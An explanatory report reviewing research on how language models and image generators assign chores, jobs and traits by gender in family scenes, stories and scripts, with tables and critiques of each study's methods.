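A model that describes a mother and a father separately can have both of them cook, but when it writes a scene with both at home, giving a chore to one usually means not giving it to the other. In American couples where both parents work full time, mothers do about two-thirds of the cooking and kitchen clean-up, so a realistic dataset would often give these chores to the mother, but far from always.

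Most of the evidence on how models divide work between two parents comes from related tasks rather than full household scenarios. In two large experiments, models from 2023 and 2024 divided tasks between men and women in short problems about couples, workplaces and schools. Much newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Two smaller studies examined family stories, and one of them used chatbots from late 2025 and early 2026. None of the four studies reports how any single chore was split between roles, so they are better evidence that a model leans one way than of how often it gives a mother a particular chore, such as washing up.

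### Four people and four tasks

For *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, Borah and Mihalcea (2024) had GPT-4 write 111 scenarios in seven domains: family, office, hospital, politics, law enforcement, education and team dynamics. Each scenario has three or four characters and the same number of tasks, with one stereotypically male task for each man and one stereotypically female task for each woman. The characters have a name and a gender but no job or skills, so a model has little except gender to base its assignments on.

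A household version might have Laura, Emma, Daniel and Max divide up cooking, laundry, a broken cupboard and a tyre check. The researchers would label the possible results like this:

| Who does the cupboard and the tyres | Who does the cooking and the laundry | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel and Max | Laura and Emma | Stereotypical | +1 |
| One man and one woman | One man and one woman | Neutral | 0 |
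| Laura and Emma | Daniel and Max | Anti-stereotypical | −1 |

The bias score is the average of these values over all assignments:

bias score = (stereotypical assignments − anti-stereotypical assignments) / all assignments

Of the 24 ways to give four tasks to four people, four are stereotypical, four are anti-stereotypical and 16 are neutral. A model that assigned tasks at random would therefore score 0 and produce a stereotypical result 17% of the time. When GPT-4 received a whole scenario in one request, 71% of its assignments were stereotypical, 28% were neutral and 1% were anti-stereotypical, for a score of 0.70. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.52 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 0.49.

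The chance score can be above zero, however. Suppose two women and one man each do one task. If the man gets the male task, the result is stereotypical, and if he gets either female task, it is neutral. No arrangement counts as anti-stereotypical, so random assignment would score 0.33. GPT-4's 0.70 is well above that too, but a low positive score could be partly due to chance.

The score also depends on someone's judgement of which tasks are male and which are female. In one family scenario, Rachel checks the car's oil and tyres before a road trip, Michael packs the luggage into the boot, Kevin makes sandwiches and Susan chooses games. GPT-4's explanation of why this division is unbiased treats packing the luggage as traditionally feminine. Someone who pictures a father loading the car would call it masculine. Eight human annotators agreed with 86% of GPT-4's verdicts on whether assignments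 were biased.

Borah and Mihalcea show the scores for the family domain in charts, without exact figures. All three models had positive scores there, meaning that stereotypical assignments outnumbered anti-stereotypical ones. But family, politics and law were the three domains in which GPT-4 did not have the highest score of the three models. The 0.70 is an average across all seven domains, most of them about work or school, so quoting it as a result about parents would be a mistake.

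### When the characters discuss who does what

A household simulator could give each family member a separate copy of a model and have the copies discuss who does which chores. That might seem fairer than having one model decide for everybody, since each character can object. Borah and Mihalcea tested this idea on their scenarios. Each copy played one character and proposed a full division of the tasks without seeing the other proposals. The characters then defended their proposals and tried to reach a consensus over two rounds of discussion, before each gave a final answer.

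| Model | One request, no discussion | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Discussion raised the bias score for every model, though only slightly for Mistral, and in all seven domains, including family. But GPT-4's final answers were less stereotyped than those it gave when it divided the tasks alone. Going by these figures, a designer who replaced a single GPT-4 request with a family discussion would have reduced the bias, even though it rose during the discussion.

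The increase was larger in another version of the experiment, where the researchers privately told every character to claim the same task. This made the first proposals less stereotyped, with scores of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.25 for Mistral, but both models scored 0.57 after discussion. GPT-4 ended at 0.62, but its published starting score of 0.49 is doubtful because the three percentages behind it add up to 117%.

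Borah and Mihalcea compare the increase to groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress dissent. A simpler possible explanation is that the characters were trying to agree, and it's easier to agree on a stereotype. With four people, there are 16 neutral divisions, so two characters who both propose one will often propose different ones. There are only four stereotypical divisions, and all of them give the kitchen work to the same people. The researchers did not test either explanation.

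In the discussions, the models also gave the characters abilities that nobody had written for them. In a school scenario about a computer science project, models justified their choices by describing the men as logical and technically strong and the women as creative and organised. GPT-4 picked a man every time it had to choose a team leader. In a household simulator that saves memories, an invented skill could determine who does the repairs from then on.

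### Julia, Ben and the wedding workshop

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) had models write short profiles of a young husband and wife, such as Ben and Julia. The researchers then told the models that the couple were running two workshops, for example one on weddings and one on management, and had them recommend who should lead each. Other versions used topics such as home, children, salary and business.

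The decision score is the share of choices that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 means no overall preference and 1 means the wife always gets the family topic. GPT-4 scored 0.99 in a pilot that ended in January 2024 and 0.86 when the team repeated the test that spring. In the repeat, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 0.84 and Claude 3 Opus 0.76, and the average over eight models was 0.74.

The result depended heavily on the scenario. Bai and colleagues tested the same choice in two other settings that GPT-4 had helped write, and GPT-4 scored 0.60 in one and 0.80 in the other. With only 50 attempts, 0.60 is not clearly different from an even split. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 0.20 in one of these settings, so it usually gave the family topic to the husband. One couple in one situation is therefore a poor basis for a general claim about a model, even when the first result is as extreme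 as 0.99.

A related test was just as sensitive to vocabulary. Bai and colleagues gave models a list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and had them write either a woman's or a man's name next to each. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that all the family words went to the woman and all the work words to the man. GPT-4 scored about 0.9 with two wordings of the instructions. When the team replaced the listed words with synonyms, such as "nuptials" for "wedding", the score fell to 0.17.

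In the workshop test, the stereotype can also come from the character profiles. If the model has already made Julia an event planner and Ben a team manager, it makes sense to give her the wedding workshop.

Borah and Mihalcea wrote a similar case by hand to show models what biased reasoning looks like. John, an investment banker, and Jane, a professor, both have important meetings on their daughter's birthday. In the biased answer, Jane looks after the child and plans the party, mainly because a professor's schedule is more flexible. Flexible hours are a good reason for a parent to stay at home, provided that they would also keep John at home if he were the professor. A swap test could check this.

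### One person at a time, or two together

GPT-4 showed less bias when asked about one person at a time than when asked to choose between two. In one test, Bai and colleagues asked whether a female student should study science, and it answered yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. When they asked it to divide a science class and a humanities class between a male and a female family member, it followed the stereotype and assigned science to the male in 76% of cases.

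A small preference is enough to produce this difference. A model that rates science as suitable for both a man and a woman, but slightly more suitable for the man, can answer yes for each when asked about them separately. If it has to choose between them, the slight preference may decide every case. The same could happen with chores when a second parent joins the scene.

Direct questions are even less likely to reveal the problem. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people, but it usually gave the management workshop to Ben. Anyone checking a system that generates two-parent households should therefore test it on scenes with both parents present.

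A model that has Julia lead a workshop on weddings may still have Ben do the dishes. The closest evidence on how models divide housework comes from stories about families at home.

### Parents in ChatGPT's stories

Sarıkaya and Yılmaz, in *Reflections of ChatGPT on Gender Discourse*, a study from 2024, began by asking ChatGPT directly how men and women divide tasks. The answers were gender-neutral, so the researchers switched to stories. They collected ten, each about 150 words long, and published all of them in full. Five show people dividing up specific tasks:

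| Story | The woman | The man |
|---|---|---|
| A family's Sunday | Makes coffee, pours juice, prepares vegetables | Makes pancakes, grills dinner |
| Parents' daily routine | Makes coffee, tidies the kitchen | Makes breakfast, takes the children to school |
| A couple's "home care activities" | Makes breakfast, helps with bathing and dressing, organises medicines | Cleans, does the laundry, buys groceries, plans meals |
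| Preparing for a holiday | Packs, checks the travel documents | Researches sights, organises the itinerary |
| A sister and brother caring for their parents | Manages medicines, cooks, coordinates doctor visits | Does repairs, organises appointments, keeps the parents company |

In the stories Sarıkaya and Yılmaz studied, men make breakfast in two of the three that include one, and a husband does the cleaning and laundry. The stories are therefore more mixed than their conclusion that the kitchen is the woman's domain and men do the work outside the home. That husband would be unusual in the United States, where women do laundry on about three times as many days as men.

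The researchers' expectations seem to have shaped some of their readings. They say the Sunday father only flips pancakes, although pancakes are most of the breakfast. In a story about a couple watching television, John likes the end of the sofa nearest his snacks, and they take this to mean that he controls where the couple sit. The story about the brother and sister supports them better. Ella arrives early each morning to do the daily care, while Liam does repairs and plays board games.

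The wording of the prompts probably affected the results as well. "Home care" often means looking after someone who is ill, which would explain why Laura organises medicines and helps with bathing. A prompt about housework might have led to a different division of tasks.

Ten stories can still disprove a claim that something never happens. For example, ChatGPT wrote a husband who does the laundry, so it is able to. But ten stories are too few to establish how often something happens. If fathers make breakfast in two stories out of three, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 9% to 99%.

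### Stoic fathers and crying mothers

More recent chatbots produced a different kind of contrast. For *Insidious by Design*, Sioux McKenna and Nompilo Tshuma sent 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. Sixteen were questions about economic development. The other 96 came from pairing 12 names with two story openings and sending each pairing to all four chatbots. In one opening the character gets out of bed, and in the other the character collects a matric certificate (the South African school-leaving qualification) and can't wait to tell the family.

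In nearly all the stories, according to McKenna and Tshuma, fathers are restrained and practical. They are "in the shed", they smell of engine oil, and they respond to good news with a nod or a very slight smile. The word "stoic" comes up often. Mothers cry, hug their children and say what the moment means. In one of Grok's stories, a mother drops her wooden spoon to hug her daughter Jean, who has just passed her exams with three distinctions. In Daily Maverick, a South African news site, McKenna and Tshuma write that the mother delivers the story's "emotional payload".

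Counting chores would miss most of the differences between the parents in a scene, such as who hugs the child or who is out in the shed. Swapping their tasks wouldn't help if the father still cooked in silence and the mother still cried while repairing the engine. An audit of stories, unlike one of schedules, could also record where each parent is, who speaks and who comforts the child.

The way the study reports its stories is a bigger problem than the number of them. Only the certificate prompt mentions a family, and it accounts for 48 of the stories. A stoic father in all 48 would have been strong evidence of a very common pattern, at least for that prompt. But McKenna and Tshuma give quotations instead of counts, so readers can't tell how many fathers were stoic, or whether some mothers were too. They call their findings suggestive rather than definitive.

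Another reason for caution is that the only family prompt calls for an emotional scene, in which somebody is likely to cry. The same chatbots might write calmer mothers in an everyday scene. But the emotional prompt would not explain why the father so rarely cries, which is the more interesting finding and could be checked with a simple count.

### Housework in generated pictures

Studies of image generators provide the numbers that the story studies lack, but for people alone or in groups of one gender, not for couples. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave five open image generators 3,217 prompts that did not mention gender, such as a person doing an everyday activity. They made over three million pictures and used a program to label the people in them as male or female. They then removed pictures that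 showed both a man and a woman or in which the gender was unclear, which left about 2.3 million.

Women appeared in 68% of the laundry pictures, 66% of the dishwashing pictures and 65% of the bed-making pictures, but in only 15% of the lawn-mowing pictures and 5% of those showing other outside work on the house.

Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the generators exaggerate real differences in everyday activities. They say they could test this only for occupations because comparable statistics don't exist for other situations, but time-use surveys allow a rough check. The last column below uses the 2025 American figures for the percentage of women and men who did each task on an average day, and divides the women's percentage by the sum of the two.

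| Activity in the pictures | Women's share in the pictures | Closest survey category | Women's share in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby care | 88% | Physical care of children at home | 65% |
| Laundry | 68% | Laundry | 74% |
| Washing dishes | 66% | Kitchen clean-up | 68% |
| Cleaning and vacuuming | 56% | Cleaning indoors | 67% |
| Yard work | 16% | Lawn and garden | 44% |
| Car maintenance | 8% | Vehicles | 24% |

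The categories don't match exactly. For example, "lawn and garden" includes growing flowers, while the yard work in the pictures includes cutting wood. Even so, the gaps for baby care, yard work and cars are large enough to suggest that the generators amplify real differences. The generators associated indoor cleaning with women, but the association was weaker than in the survey, so a dataset built from these pictures would show men cleaning more often than they really do.

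One likely reason is that the generators produced more men than women overall. A general skew toward male characters would exaggerate the stereotype for mowing the lawn and weaken it for vacuuming.

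## Why do models sometimes make the cook a man?

Language models can also produce more men than women, even in roles that people associate with women. Kazemi and colleagues, a team led from the World Bank, asked five general-purpose models who usually cooks, and the answers came to 16% men. When the same models wrote scripts about a cook, the cook was a man 79% of the time. But other researchers have found AI-written stories in which women hold most of the jobs.

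All this evidence comes from scripts, stories and profiles built around one main character, not from scenes with two parents.

### The cook in the question and the cook in the script

Kazemi and colleagues surveyed 695 people (260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States). They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, which tend to reach younger, more urban and better-educated people. The survey's 22 roles are twelve occupations, such as engineer and hairdresser, and ten domestic activities, such as grocery shopping.

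The team then tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from late 2025, four open models from Meta and Mistral (two of them from 2024), and three models adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. When asked directly, the five general models matched local opinion well, with an average correlation of 0.81. Across all eight models, the correlation was about 0.23 lower when they wrote scripts than when they were asked directly.

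The cook's gender changed more than that of any other role, but this may be partly because the two prompts suggested different meanings of "cook". Kazemi and colleagues count "cook" as an occupation, and their ten domestic activities don't include cooking, cleaning or laundry. Their direct question asked who in a country's communities "typically does the following", followed only by the word "Cook". A model could easily take that to mean the daily chore, which women mostly do. The script prompt asked for a person whose occupation was cook, which suggests a restaurant. The jump from 16% to 79% may therefore come partly from comparing mothers cooking at home with professional chefs.

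The domestic activities are a better guide to family scenes. The table shows average scores for all eight models, on the scale from −2 (men) to +2 (women).

| Role | Direct question | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Daily purchases | +1.75 | +0.47 |
| Caring for the elderly | +1.58 | +0.28 |
| Grocery shopping | +1.57 | −0.01 |
| Educating and disciplining children | +1.41 | −0.06 |
| Entertaining guests | +1.34 | −0.08 |
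| Playing with children | +1.31 | −0.52 |
| Earning money | −0.67 | −0.22 |
| Large household purchases | −0.76 | −0.60 |
| Representing the household in the community | −0.86 | −0.17 |
| Household authority | −1.02 | −0.81 |
| Cook (an occupation in this study) | +1.16 | −0.94 |

All ten activities ended closer to zero than they began, with the six that the models associated with women moving towards men and the four that they associated with men moving towards women. Only playing with children moved clearly from one side to the other. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the male-leaning roles had little room to become more male, but a score of −0.67 is a long way from −2. For domestic activities, the scripts were mostly just less lopsided than the answers, so "models prefer men" is too simple a description.

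### How the scoring affects the result

Some of that movement towards zero may come from the scoring, which gives a 0 to scripts with no single main character or no clear gender. Two people read English versions of 160 scripts, and both identified a specific gender in only 71 of them. The automatic label agreed with theirs in 69 of those 71, so the labels are reliable when the gender is clear.

The percentages have the same weakness because they are converted from these scores, with a score of 0 becoming 50% male. In 100 scripts, a figure of 79% could come from 79 men and 21 women, or from 58 men, 42 unclear characters and no women. Either way, male cooks greatly outnumber female ones.

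Direct answers can also score +1 or −1, which scripts can't. When the team reduced the direct answers to the same three values as the scripts, the average shift towards men shrank from 0.72 to 0.54 points. Under the strictest statistical test, the smaller shift just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). The shift is probably real, but its size depends on how researchers score the answers.

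### Results by language

The shift was largest in Hindi and Yoruba. These figures combine all 22 roles, converted to percentages in the same way.

| Country and language | Male share, direct question | Male share, scripts | Shift towards men |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% | 1.36 points |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% | 1.27 |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% | 0.64 |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% | 0.44 |
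| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% | 0.39 (not significant) |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% | 0.37 (not significant) |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% | 0.30 (not significant) |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% | 0.23 (not significant) |

The English scripts have exactly the same figure for all four countries. The team may have pooled the scripts across countries, in which case the table can't show whether an Indian character was more likely to be a man than an American one.

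Translation may explain some of the differences between languages. The Hindi word for "person" is grammatically masculine, so the sample Hindi prompt in the paper uses masculine verb forms, which could make a model more likely to write about a man. Grammar is a less likely explanation in Yoruba and Swahili, whose pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she". The sample Hausa prompt asks for "some Nigerians" working as doctors, and scripts about groups score 0, so this wording could have hidden part of a shift.

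The Yoruba prompt for the cook contained an error that confused "cook" with "police officer", but this can't explain the main result. Yoruba accounted for about an eighth of the general models' scripts, so even if every cook in the Yoruba scripts was a man, leaving them out would lower the share of male cooks only from 79% to 76%. Half of the general models' scripts were in English, and even if every cook in the other half was a man, at least 58% of the cooks in the English scripts must have been men too.

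### More women, in the same order

Stories about people at work often show the opposite imbalance, with more women than men. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had each of ten models, most from 2024, write 75 story openings about a named character for each of 106 occupations. They inferred each character's gender from the name. Women made up roughly 65% to more than 80% of the characters, depending on the model. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, and at least 80% were men in only five.

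The models moved nearly every job towards women but left the jobs in much the same order, so the stereotypes remained. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most female to most male for each model, then compared that ranking with one based on American employment figures and one based on people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. All ten models matched the ratings more closely than the employment figures. The difference was small for GPT-4o, which scored 0.57 against the ratings and 0.54 against the employment figures, on a scale where 1 means an identical order.

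An older model departed from gender stereotypes much more for some jobs than for others. In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT on 66 jobs, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. Women were the main characters in 66% of the stories, including 97% of those about doctors. Carpenters and butchers stayed male, while chefs were about as likely to be women as men.

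Models can also turn a slight leaning into near-uniformity. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations, generated by four American, Chinese and French models. The models tended to give each occupation one dominant gender instead of reproducing the mix in the real workforce.

Female characters are rare when the characters are animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which a talking animal announces that it must go to a farm, a kitchen, a river or a store. In 57.2% of the 23,800 stories, the model used "it" or a similar neutral pronoun, or repeated the animal's name. Another 40.6% had a masculine animal and 2.2% a feminine one. Feminine animals were no more common in the kitchen stories, where 40.0% of the animals were masculine and 1.8%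 feminine. GPT-5.1, which also wrote scripts for Kazemi and colleagues, used masculine pronouns most often, in 65.2% of its stories.

People favour male animals too, but less strongly. When readers of a data journalism site completed the river version of the story, 39.8% made the animal masculine and 13.4% made it feminine. With the same setting, models made it masculine in 31.6% of stories and feminine in 2.8%. Among animals given a gender, about 75% were masculine in people's stories and 92% in models' stories.

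### Casting one person or dividing work between two

A model can make most lone cooks men and still have mothers do most of the cooking in families. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested both situations. When a model invents a single cook, its general tendency to favour male or female characters can decide the cook's gender. When a scene includes both a mother and a father, their genders are already set, so who cooks depends on which task the model associates more strongly with women.

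Suppose that, in stories about one person, a model makes 40% of cooks and 10% of repairers women. It then writes a scene in which one parent cooks and the other fixes a cupboard. If it uses the same probabilities to choose between the two possible arrangements, the odds that the mother cooks and the father does the repair are

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.1) = 6

The mother cooks in six scenes out of seven, or 86%, although this model's lone cooks are usually men. Another model might lean towards women, making 90% of lone cooks and 60% of lone repairers female. Its odds of having the mother cook are (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6), which is also 6. These figures are invented, but they show how a general leaning can cancel out and leave only the difference between the tasks. That difference remained in Chen and colleagues' rankings, and it could produce the stereotyped divisions that other researchers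 found when models had to choose between a man and a woman.

An experiment could test this by giving one model the same household tasks in two kinds of scene, one with a single adult of unstated gender and the other with a mother and a father, whose names are swapped in half of the runs. Every prompt would specify cooking at home, to rule out restaurant chefs. The researchers could use English and Hindi, since the leaning towards men seems to differ most between them. If the inference is right, lone cooks will more often be men in Hindi than in English, but mothers will do about the same share of the cooking in two-parent scenes in both languages. If fathers also cook more in the Hindi scenes, the leaning also affects how the model divides cooking between parents.

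### Do models copy films?

Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the male characters come from film and television. They cite research that found about three male characters for every female one, or 75% male. Across the 22 roles, the general models averaged 44% male when asked directly and 66% when writing scripts, so the scripts were closer to that 75%. The languages with the largest shifts also have film industries with a documented bias. For example, a study of about 4,000 Bollywood subtitle scripts found men mentioned alongside occupations three to five times as often as women.

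A similar percentage doesn't establish a cause, and the team did not trace the scripts to the models' training text. Films also don't easily explain the domestic results. In a study of 232 Nigerian films, only 18% of the female characters had paid work. A model that copied those films closely should have put women in charge of the shopping and the children, but the scripts moved these activities away from women. Films could still explain the results if models learned mainly that the lead character is a man, whatever the character is doing. The prompts covered both films and podcasts, and in that case the shift should be larger for films.

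### Does alignment training add women?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra women come from alignment training, which is done after a model's initial training to make it follow instructions and avoid offensive output. They compared their models with GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019, before alignment training was common, and made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL is also smaller and was trained on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment.

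*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) provides a better test by comparing four stages of one model, OLMo 3 7B. At each stage, the model wrote short narratives about people in 15 jobs. Compared with the original model, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.3 times as high after training on example answers, 2.8 times as high after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 3.1 times as high after the last stage, which used tasks with checkable solutions. A 3.1-fold increase in the odds would take a job from 50% women to about 76%. The job stereotypes remained, and the chef was still less likely to be a woman than the teacher or the nurse.

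This supports the idea that later training adds women without removing stereotypes, at least in one small model. Later training can't be the only reason for the added women, because the original model already overrepresented them relative to the real workforce in nearly all of 84 jobs. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the model to fill in missing details "for example: name, gender, ethnicity", so this wasn't strictly open generation.

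Word counts don't explain the increase either. In the example answers used for training, female words such as "she" and "mother" were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 jobs referred to men. The contrast between accepted and rejected answers may matter more. *How far can bias go?* reports that the preference data for an older OLMo model had a male imbalance of 20.4% in the rejected answers and 12.8% in the accepted ones. Training a model to avoid the rejected answers could also have steered it away from male characters.

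Alignment might also exaggerate an existing leaning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports larger gender bias scores in models trained on human ratings. It attributes them to less varied output, which lowering the temperature also produces. But the later training of OLMo 3 made its word choices slightly less predictable, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

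If alignment adds women, models may still write male characters in Hindi scripts and animal stories because alignment hasn't covered those cases. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have worked on stories about doctors and flight attendants but not on stories about talking animals. Developers may also have done less of this work in Hindi and Yoruba than in English. None of these studies tested this explanation, and the Hausa result doesn't fit it well.

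### A model trained on conversations with mothers

Results from one model suggest that a small, specialised set of training text can also matter. UlizaLlama3 is a Swahili version of Meta's Llama 3, and its developers trained it further on conversations mostly from pregnant women and new mothers. It was the only one of Kazemi and colleagues' eight models to shift towards women, by 0.26 points, which was at the edge of statistical significance. The five general models all shifted towards men in Swahili, so the language is unlikely to be the reason.

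The conversations with mothers are a plausible cause, but the scores don't show that the model wrote more women. On large household purchases, for example, the model's average score was −1.35 when it was asked directly and exactly 0 in scripts. Scripts with equal numbers of men and women would average 0, but so would scripts in which nobody's gender was clear. A better test would train two copies of the same model, one on conversations with mothers and one on similar conversations with fathers, and count the men, women and unclear characters separately.

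## How are sons, daughters and schoolwork portrayed?

Models can stereotype the children in a family as well as the parents, through the stories they write for a daughter, the careers they suggest for a son and which child they show struggling with fractions. The evidence comes from bedtime stories, career lists, simulated conversations and tutoring prompts rather than full household scenarios, and it is strongest for stories and weakest for homework.

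### Bedtime stories

Muthukumarana and colleagues ran the largest study, using prompts that differed only in the narrator, the family's country of origin and the child's gender. They requested five stories for every combination and discarded about 6% as refusals or failures. Ten of the 16 models they tested date from 2024, and the others, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are newer.

The researchers measured agency and communion by counting how often the stories used words from published dictionaries. Agency words suggest acting and achieving, and communion words suggest warmth and connection. Stories for sons had 34.88 agency words per 1,000, which is 8.5% more than the 32.14 in stories for daughters. The percentages in the table compare sons and daughters in the same way, but also adjust for the model, country and narrator.

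| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.7 | 31.2 | +1.7% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.02 | 0.04 | +112% |

These differences are too small for a parent to notice in any one story. A 150-word story for a son would contain about 5.2 agency words, compared with 4.8 for a daughter, and 6.9 communion words, compared with 7.4. The career figure looks large, but it is based on only 320 matches in the whole collection.

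Sons' stories had a higher ratio of agency words to communion words than daughters' stories in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, although the difference for Mistral 7B was too small to distinguish from chance. The ratio was 16% higher for sons on average, and the largest gap, about 49%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models tested. The difference was in the same direction for all 35 countries, but its size varied. Sons' stories had 16% more agency words when the family came from Iran and less than 1% more when it came from the Philippines.

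### Tone and action

Word counts are better at measuring how warm a story sounds than what its characters do. When three reviewers compared 50 matched pairs of stories, their judgements of warmth had a correlation of 0.67 with the communion counts. For agency, the correlation was only 0.25, which could be due to chance. A girl who climbs a cliff to rescue a goat is acting decisively even if the story contains few of the dictionary's agency words. The counts also cover every character, so a forceful grandmother raises the story's agency score. The evidence that daughters hear warmer language is therefore stronger than the evidence that sons hear about more capable heroes.

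Using a newer model as the judge did not solve this problem. A model that the researchers call GPT Astra-6 rated the same pairs, and its agreement with the human reviewers was between 0.18 and 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers did not separate the gender of the child hearing the story from the gender of its hero, and the two may differ. If models usually write about a boy for a son and a girl for a daughter, the differences between the stories may come from how models write male and female characters in general.

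When the prompt mentions no particular child, girls may feature less than boys in the story. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked five models for a simple story that a child could understand and counted the gendered words, including names. In four of the models, 69% to 73% of these words were male, while the smallest model was close to even. When the prompt required a stereotypically feminine trait, such as empathy, the male share for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 72% to about 61%, still a majority.

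### Mothers and fathers as narrators

The narrator's gender made little difference to the main result. Muthukumarana and colleagues compared mothers with fathers, grandmothers with grandfathers, older sisters with older brothers, and aunts with uncles as narrators. Sons' stories had 7.5% more agency words than daughters' stories when a woman told them and 9.6% more when a man did. They had 6.1% fewer communion words when a woman told them and 8.1% fewer when a man did. Chance could explain both differences between female and male narrators.

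The narrator had a clearer effect on words about being friendly and outgoing. Sons' stories had 11% fewer of these words than daughters' stories when the narrator was female, and 18% fewer when the narrator was male. The gap was 22% for fathers and 9% for grandmothers. A model therefore seems to distinguish more between sons and daughters when it writes as a father, at least in how sociable the story sounds.

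Among stories told by mothers and fathers, agency words were most common when a father told a story to a son, and communion words when a mother told one to a daughter. A dataset with many father–son and mother–daughter scenes could therefore look more stereotyped than one with a mix of parent–child pairs, even if the same model wrote both.

### Looking for the cause inside a model

The researchers also looked for the source of the difference inside one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The model represents each piece of the prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates that list in each of its 28 layers. The prompt states the child's gender, so it is unsurprising that a classifier could identify it from the hidden state at the end of the prompt with at least 99.75% accuracy, even for countries that were not in the classifier's training data.

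A model can store a fact without using it, so the researchers tried changing the stored information. They gave the model a prompt about a son but replaced the final hidden state with the one from the matching prompt about a daughter, and did the reverse. If that state controlled the tone, the son's story should have become more like a daughter's. For comparison, they made random changes of the same size.

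One experiment swapped the gender information at three layers of the model, with 96 combinations of country and narrator. Without any changes, the stories followed the usual pattern of giving sons more agency and daughters more communion. The effect of the swap did not reliably differ from that of a random change in any of the 12 comparisons.

The experiment shows that the model keeps track of the child's gender, but not that this hidden state shapes the story. Other parts of the model could still do so, because the swap changed only the last position in the prompt, and the model could still use the earlier word that gave the child's gender as it wrote. Adding the hidden states to a statistical prediction also did not improve estimates of which combinations of country and narrator would have the largest gaps.

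### Career suggestions

An older experiment found much larger differences in the careers that ChatGPT suggested to children. Due, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, so the results describe a past version. Each prompt gave a child's name and age and asked for ten things the child could become. The names were popular girls' and boys' names, and the ages ranged from 10 to 16. The researchers collected 1,120 lists in English, Danish, Catalan and Hindi.

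Boys received more job suggestions in science, technology and engineering in all four languages. In a small pilot, lists for "John" averaged 3.6 such jobs and lists for "Anna" averaged 2.4. The most extreme example in the main experiment was a 15-year-old Aiden, who got 7.5, including robotics engineer and data scientist. An Isabella of the same age got 1.5, along with environmental activist and social worker. A suggestion that covered two fields counted as half.

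In English, ten-year-old girls and boys received about the same number of suggestions for specialised doctors (24 and 25.5), but 13 of the girls' suggestions were for paediatricians, compared with 3 of the boys'. Girls also received more suggestions about animals, art and writing, while boys received more about sport.

ChatGPT sometimes departed from the usual stereotypes, suggesting science to girls more often in Catalan and becoming a doctor to girls more often in Hindi. The totals depended on how the researchers sorted the jobs. They left astronauts out of the science and technology count because ChatGPT suggested that job so often, including in every English list for a ten-year-old. They counted "game developer" fully as technology, but "game designer" as half technology and half art.

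No one seems to have directly repeated this work with newer models. The closest later study, *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), examined career essays written by a model. With a neutral prompt, 35% of the recommended jobs matched the stereotype for the person's gender. The recommendations differed little between men and women, and leaned towards stereotypically male careers for both. With a deliberately biased prompt, 74% of the jobs matched the stereotype, and the model steered no woman towards a stereotypically male one. The neutral result suggests that models may now give sons and daughters more similar advice, but the tasks are too different to establish a trend.

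### Who helps with homework?

No study appears to have counted who helps with homework in a large set of generated families. In real American families, women help more often than men.

The closest evidence comes from Ye and Gao (2024), in *Simulating Family Conversations using LLMs*. They had a model play both a parent and a child in 150 short conversations, half with Mixtral 8x7B and half with GPT-4 Turbo, both released in late 2023. They gave the parent a description of one of four parenting styles and told the child only to talk about something in daily life.

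The children in Mixtral's conversations usually began by asking for help with maths homework, whatever the parenting style, and some of these conversations turned into long calculations. Those in GPT-4's conversations raised more varied subjects. When the parent was supposed to be warm but firm, "fractions" was among the 50 most common words in Mixtral's conversations, while GPT-4's list included "baking" and "cookies".

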